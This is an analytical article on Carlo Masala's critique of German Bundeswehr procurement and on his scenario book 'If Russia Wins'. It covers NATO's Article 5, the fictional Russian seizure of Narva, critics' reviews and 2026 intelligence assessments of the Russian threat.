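Seven weeks after the debate, Masala criticised the government from the other direction. ntv's *Masala kritisiert "planlose" Einkäufe bei der Bundeswehr* (2026) reported on 27 August that he found the Bundeswehr's purchases rather arbitrary and asked which *Kriegsbild* they were based on. Some in the governing coalition also questioned the buying strategy. *Sicherheitsexperte kritisiert Bundeswehr-Aufrüstung als planlos* (2026), a report on a financial news site, described his remarks as sharp criticism of Defence Minister Boris Pistorius's armament strategy.

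A *Kriegsbild* ("picture of war") is an army's idea of the war it may have to fight, including against whom, where, for how long and with what weapons. It affects almost every purchase. An army that expects a sudden, limited attack needs troops and air defence close to the border from the first hour. One that expects a war lasting years, like the one in Ukraine, needs reserves of people, large stocks of ammunition and factories that can replace cheap weapons as fast as the enemy destroys them. Because no budget can maximise all of these, an army without a clear picture is likely to buy whatever its branches and suppliers have always wanted.

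The question also exposes a weakness in what Masala said in July, when he measured the Bundeswehr's gaps by NATO's plans and by the tanks missing from its brigades. Those plans are based on assumptions about how wars are fought, and if drones have changed that, filling every tank brigade may be the wrong goal. Masala can consistently support both demands only if he thinks the plans are still broadly right.

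Others were more specific about what the Bundeswehr should buy. ntv's *Top-Ökonom* (2026) had reported on 10 August that Moritz Schularick, president of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, thought Pistorius was investing in the wrong things, under the heading "tanks instead of drones". The ministry was to modernise the Bundeswehr by 2030 with €700 billion, but Schularick said this would not work given how it was spending the money. DW's *Is Germany investing in the right weapons?* (2026) explained such criticism by pointing to Ukraine and Iran, where drones costing tens of thousands had proved effective against weapons costing many millions. Critics also feared that slow procurement could derail the programme.

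Masala's question about the *Kriegsbild* does not amount to a call for drones instead of tanks, and Schularick's position should not be attributed to him. He has discussed drones in public mainly as a political problem. After Poland shot down Russian drones in its airspace in September 2025, he discussed the incident on a podcast of the Bundeswehr's centre for military history and social sciences. SPARTANAT's *Drama, threats, and drones* (2025) lists the questions for that episode, including whether Russia wanted to provoke NATO or to distract from its own military weakness. His 2022 remarks on artificial intelligence concerned automated analysis for early warning of crises, not weapons.

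Lausitzer Rundschau's *Die Bundeswehr beschafft längst nicht nur „Altmetall“* (2026) responded to the critics, arguing that experts who accuse the Bundeswehr of buying the wrong equipment oversimplify, although it agreed that the forces are not modern. The record partly supports this. DW reported in January that the purchases for 2026 include combat drones for the first time. Germany has also promised to station an armoured brigade permanently in Lithuania, which needs tanks even if drones make them more vulnerable.

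The government can also point to the military strategy it published in April 2026, which *Reading Germany's Rearmament* (Pawlak, 2026) describes as reputedly the first in the Bundeswehr's history. Signed by the chief of defence, Carsten Breuer, the strategy describes the threats around Germany and explains how the Bundeswehr intends to deter an attack as part of NATO, how it would fight if deterrence failed, and how it will acquire the means to do so. This makes it hard to claim that the Bundeswehr has no picture of war at all.

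Masala's complaint makes more sense as one about the link between the strategy and the planned purchases. According to Table.Media's *Pistorius’ plan for the Bundeswehr* (2026), members of parliament had immediately noticed a similar gap. They thought the new documents were a solid basis but lacked concrete, measurable goals. Without such goals, nobody outside the ministry can check whether a given order follows from the strategy. There may be good reasons to keep some of them secret, since Russia would read them too, but the ministry could still show members of parliament in confidence which task each large purchase serves.

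In September, Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Eine Strategie ist nicht zu erkennen* ("No Strategy Is Discernible") that experts still questioned whether the government would wisely invest the growing defence budget, planned at €140 billion for 2027.

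## If Russia Wins and the risk of a limited attack on NATO

Masala's most widely read book, *Wenn Russland gewinnt* (2025), published in English as *If Russia Wins*, is a short scenario in which Russia seizes an Estonian town and NATO does nothing. The central issue is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all.

### What Article 5 requires

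Article 5 does not oblige NATO members to go to war when an ally is attacked. Each member must help the ally with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), this vague wording goes back to a disagreement in the late 1940s. The Europeans wanted the United States to send troops automatically if they were attacked, but the Americans would not promise to do so.

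The duty to help arises when a member has suffered an armed attack and asks for help or agrees to it. The treaty sets no procedure for deciding whether this has happened. In practice the members discuss it in the North Atlantic Council, which works by consensus. But the duty falls on each member individually, and any member can help the victim without waiting for the rest. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council gave conditional backing within a day and took three weeks to confirm that the article applied. It then agreed on eight measures, such as sharing intelligence and opening airspace, none of which committed an ally to combat.

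A large invasion would in some ways be easier to respond to than a small one. If Russian divisions were heading for Warsaw, the allies would be fighting for Poland's survival and perhaps their own, which would justify enormous risks. Much less would be at stake if Russia took only one town, but a war with a nuclear power could still escalate.

Speed makes this worse, because an attacker who takes the town overnight and then stops leaves the next move to the defenders. Strategists call this a *fait accompli*. Grygiel (2025) points out in *Can a Dithering Europe Stop Russia?* that a counterattack would take weeks to prepare and would involve striking bases in Russia. NATO would then appear to be widening a war that Moscow had declared over.

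The usual protection is a "tripwire" of allied troops in the threatened country, whose deaths would draw their own governments into the war. In Masala's story, the British-led NATO unit is 145 kilometres from Narva, and the Russians complete their attack before it can react.

### From Geneva to Narva

Masala sets a low bar for a Russian victory. In the foreword, which appears in both the original and the Estonian edition, *Kui Venemaa võidab* (Masala, 2025), he writes that Russia has already won if it can keep the territory it now occupies.

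In *If Russia Wins*, Ukraine signs a treaty in Geneva in 2025, giving up about a fifth of its land and renouncing NATO membership. It gets promises of reconstruction money and an international peacekeeping force, but when fighting breaks out along the dividing line, the West only reports it to the United Nations. Ukraine's economy declines, more Ukrainians leave for the EU, and Volodymyr Zelensky calls an election and loses.

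*Putin will attack Europe next* (Stallard, 2026), an interview with Masala that also retells the book's plot, describes how Europe relaxes and governments quietly drop their rearmament plans, citing tight budgets and the danger of an arms race. In the scenario, the French elect a president from the far-right National Rally in 2027. Putin hands power to a young, Western-educated economist who talks of arms control and reform, but Putin keeps his influence as head of a foundation.

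Behind this friendly front, a few senior officials plan an operation to prove that Article 5 no longer holds. One general cites Hitler's decision to send troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. Hitler intended to withdraw them if France and Britain resisted, but they did not. Masala credits a colleague, Martin Schulze Wessel, with pointing out the parallel.

In the book's scenario, the diversions start in February 2028. According to George Will's New York Sun column *Could a Russian Victory in Ukraine Signal a First Step*, Russian agents organise a flotilla of migrants that draws NATO frigates out of the Baltic, and China starts a dispute with the Philippines to distract the Americans. Someone shoots down a plane carrying the chief executive of a German arms manufacturer, and explosions hit the port that houses Britain's nuclear submarines.

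In *If Russia Wins*, two Russian brigades enter Narva on 27 March. The book describes Narva as a city of 57,000 people, 88% of them Russian speakers. Some residents join the attack with guns that Russia handed out weeks or months earlier. Estonia and NATO have been watching a Russian exercise further south, and by sunrise the Russian flag is flying from the town hall. The same night, soldiers who had travelled to the island of Hiiumaa as tourists launch an attack there, and about 400 marines land to support them. From the island, Russia can threaten a naval blockade of all three Baltic states.

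NATO meets that afternoon and again the next day. The eastern members want a decisive response, while France, Hungary and Italy stall. Reviewers disagree about Germany's position. Publishers Weekly's review, *If Russia Wins* (2026), counts it among the members that want to act, while Will counts it among the reluctant ones. Some allies suggest that Estonia has treated its Russian speakers badly. Russia's ambassador in Washington speaks of a humanitarian mission and hints at nuclear weapons. Russian special forces also plant a flag on Hans Island, between Greenland and Canada, to show that they can reach North America unnoticed.

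The American president then declares that he is "not prepared to risk World War III for Narva". Since the allies cannot agree, the secretary general asks Estonia to withdraw its request, and NATO never invokes Article 5. The last chapter is set in Moscow and Beijing on 30 March, three days after the attack.

This ending is politically conceivable, but it does not follow from the treaty. Poland, Britain or Finland could fight for Estonia while the Council was still arguing. Masala therefore has to assume that Europeans would not act without the United States. He has some grounds for this, since NATO depends on American reconnaissance and transport. In the interview with Stallard, he said Europe was extremely weak in air defence, had no long-range strike weapons yet and had too few aircraft for transport and refuelling.

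### The argument behind the story

Without the plot, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Russia wants to divide NATO, and land is secondary.
2. A limited attack can divide it.
3. The members would not risk nuclear war over one town.
4. Deterrence therefore depends on political will.

Publishers Weekly objects that Masala never adequately explains why Russia would launch a limited attack on NATO when it could take over another country outside the alliance. He gave Stallard an answer a few weeks after that review. In December 2021 Russia demanded a return to the European security order of 1997, before Poland, Hungary and the Baltic states joined NATO. The alliance will never expel them, but Putin could get much of what he wants by showing that its Article 5 guarantee is worthless, which he could not do by attacking a non-member such as Moldova.

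That explains why Russia might choose a NATO member, but not why it would take the risk. Masala also told Stallard that Trump, by threatening Greenland, was dividing NATO, which Putin had been trying to do for ten years. If so, Putin has a good reason not to attack, because an attack could reunite the allies. His invasion of Ukraine led Finland and Sweden to join NATO.

The best case against Masala on whether a limited attack would work is *The bear in the Baltics*, a December 2025 study by the European Council on Foreign Relations. It covers both an outright invasion of Estonia and an "in-and-out" campaign with local proxies, sabotage and deniable special forces. It concludes that neither could succeed strategically now or for about five to ten years after the war in Ukraine. On that estimate, even if the war had ended in 2025, as it does in Masala's book, Russia would not be ready until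 2030 at the earliest, two years after the attack in the book.

Ålander and Kohv, in *Narva Is Actually Alright*, add that Narva's Russian speakers are not loyal to Putin. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 82% of Estonia's residents said the country must resist militarily if attacked. The figure covers the whole country, so it is weak evidence about Narva.

Masala accepts that Russia would lose a full-scale war with NATO and needs time to rebuild its forces. But he argues that Russia could test whether the allies will fight without having to win a battle, and that its troops could leave Narva quickly because the city is so close to the border. If NATO drove them out, however, Article 5 would be stronger than before, so the plan makes sense only if the Kremlin is already fairly sure that the allies will hesitate.

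Foreign Policy's *But Seriously, What if Russia Wins?* (2026) asks whether NATO would risk the destruction of Birmingham for a bit of Estonian territory. Grygiel finds it equally plausible that the United States, even under Trump, would send a massive force to expel the Russians, against strong European opposition. Masala argues that Putin has got what he wanted with nuclear threats since the third day of the war in Ukraine. Western governments were cautious, but they later sent tanks and long-range missiles, so the threats delayed their help more than they prevented it.

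Masala's own misjudgment of Trump also counts against the premise. In the afterword to the later edition of *What Happens if Russia Wins the War it Started in Ukraine?*, he admits he was wrong to think the new administration might at first increase its support for Ukraine. He concludes that unpredictability is the core of Trump's politics. If so, Moscow cannot predict him either, yet the Russians in the book have a plan that depends entirely on his response.

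Masala largely agrees that political will deters nobody without weapons. He writes in the afterword that military capabilities matter more than the sums pledged, and that building them fast matters more than the official number of tanks, although he put more weight on the missing tanks in his debate with Max Mutschler. But he argues that voters who do not feel threatened will not pay for these capabilities for long. He told Stallard that Europe needs three to five years to be able to deter Russia, if the United States stays engaged, especially with its nuclear guarantee.

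Grygiel doubts that fear of being abandoned by the Americans will make Europeans willing to rearm. Most Europeans outside Central Europe think they live at a safe distance from Russia, and he expects them to remain sceptical of rearmament with or without the Americans. Gottesman, of the Renew Democracy Initiative, liked the book but found no clear argument for why Americans and Western Europeans should care about Narva, which is a real gap in a book meant to strengthen their resolve.

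The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, fears much the same crisis as Masala but draws the opposite conclusion. It thinks a clash in the Baltic could leave the United States with only bad choices, so it wants to lower tensions there. In Masala's story, conciliation invites the attack, but because he invented the story, it cannot show whether conciliation would do so in reality.

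### What a scenario can show

Masala writes in the foreword that he does not want to be a prophet, and that people usually work through scenarios to prevent the events in them. He drew on research, conversations in ministries and military staffs, and war games he joined or watched. He says that the book is not strictly scientific and that real events would be messier.

Even if an attack is unlikely, a scenario like this can expose a weakness in NATO, such as a defence of Estonia that works only if one person in Washington agrees. Defence Matters reads the book as an account of how such a crisis could unfold, rather than a forecast of when and where it will happen.

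The scenario cannot show how likely the attack is. If the plot needed eight independent events to go Russia's way, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all eight would be about 17%. Readers tend to find a story more believable when it has more details, even though each added condition makes it less likely. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow as more likely than a break in relations for any reason, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. Russia could also test NATO in many ways that Masala did not describe, so a low probability for his exact plot does not mean that the overall danger is low.

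The March 2028 date deserves even less weight. The story depends on a peace deal in 2025 and three years of recovery for Russia, but the war was still going on in November 2026.

Analysts and journalists have discussed a "Narva scenario" since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Most imagined a repeat of Crimea, with unmarked soldiers and supposed separatists, so that the allies could argue about who had attacked. Defence Matters describes Masala's version in similar terms, but in his book the brigades raise the Russian flag within hours, so nobody in NATO can seriously doubt that Russia has attacked. The allies still do nothing. Masala also adds an earlier Russian victory in Ukraine, the seizure of Hiiumaa and diversions in Africa and Asia, and he shows general readers the meetings where the alliance fails.

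This attention harms Estonia. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, reports that Narva's reputation as an easy target puts off investors and tourists. By March 2026 Narva was so well known as a flashpoint that a handful of people could make international news. That month Euronews (2026) covered an online campaign for a "People's Republic of Narva", which had a flag and a coat of arms. According to the Atlantic Council, an Estonian journalist got into the campaign's chat group and found a tiny operation, probably run from abroad.

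### Sales and reviews

C.H. Beck published the 119-page German original on 20 March 2025. Zitelmann (2026) recalls in *If Russia wins, one year on* that it reached number one on the German bestseller list. Schweitzer Online's *Wenn Russland gewinnt* (2025) lists a twelfth edition. The book also became a bestseller in the Netherlands, and publishers in nineteen territories took it on. Olena Ebel and Ruth Ahmedzai Kemp translated it into English for Atlantic Books, which published it in Britain in 2025. The American edition followed on 6 January 2026.

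Grove Atlantic, the American publisher, lists a lot of praise on its page for *If Russia Wins* (2026), but the list is a poor guide to what critics thought. It quotes Publishers Weekly on "the excitement of a thriller" and leaves out the reviewer's next remark, that the Russian side of the story is less convincing.

*Foreign Policy* compares the book with *The Third World War* (1978), in which the British general John Hackett imagined a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and the nuclear destruction of Birmingham. The reviewer finds Masala less interested than Hackett in military strategy and more interested in whether NATO would respond at all, and considers the near future he describes plausible.

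For readers who know Masala's academic work, the most searching review is the political scientist Steve Wood's *Book Review* for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Wood calls the book above all a critique of Western complacency, and notes that it shows how far realists disagree about Russia. He also reads it as a plea for a more militant liberal democracy, which he sums up with the Latin motto "let justice be done, though the world perish". The motto is awkward for a neorealist who once explained why wars for justice are so dangerous. Although Masala could answer that he is only asking Europe to balance against a threatening power, Wood has a point, because Masala ends the afterword by calling for the defence of democracy and a way of life.

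### Before 2029?

Masala has continued to warn that Russia could test NATO. In October 2026 he again named the Estonian border as a possible place for such a test, according to Zazoom's *Putin potrebbe attaccare Narva Estoniaper testare la Nato* (2026), which relays a report in *la Repubblica*. On 18 November, after he gave a lecture to a business association in Oldenburg, Walsroder Zeitung's *Carlo Masala warnt* reported his warning that this could happen before 2029.

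German officials also use 2029, but for a large-scale attack. Carsten Breuer, the chief of defence, said in 2025 that Russia could be able to launch one against NATO by then. That November Alexander Sollfrank, head of the Bundeswehr's operational command, said that Russia could already carry out a small, regional attack at any time. Masala's warning is therefore no more alarming than what German generals had said a year earlier, although they were describing Russia's capabilities, not its intentions.

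NATO's commander in Europe, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, sounded calmer in October 2026. According to ntv's *US-General* (2026), he thinks Russia would not succeed in a conventional war and is turning to "other methods". Masala agrees that Russia would not succeed in a conventional war, and in his scenario Russia tries to avoid one.

Estonia's government is more reassuring. In April 2026 its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, saw no Russian preparations for an attack on NATO or the Baltic states, according to The Moscow Times' *Estonia Dismisses Zelensky’s Claims of Russian Plans to Invade Baltics* (2026). Statement's *Narvian People’s Republic* reports that the country's foreign intelligence service had judged in February that an attack was unlikely in the next one to two years. That period ends a month before the attack in Masala's book, so the forecast does not strictly conflict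 with his scenario. The head of the service, Rosin (2026), expected to reach a similar judgement in 2027, because Estonia and Europe had given the Kremlin reason to calculate carefully.

The American intelligence assessment has moved closest to Masala's scenario. *US intelligence on alarm* (Williams, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that analysts had considered a direct Russian move against a NATO country unlikely until early 2026, but now thought a limited attack possible between that autumn and 2029. They had in mind cyberattacks, raids by unidentified armed groups or a small land incursion, which they considered improbable but more likely over time. They also thought Russia might act while still fighting in Ukraine, whereas in Masala's book it waits for a peace on its own terms.
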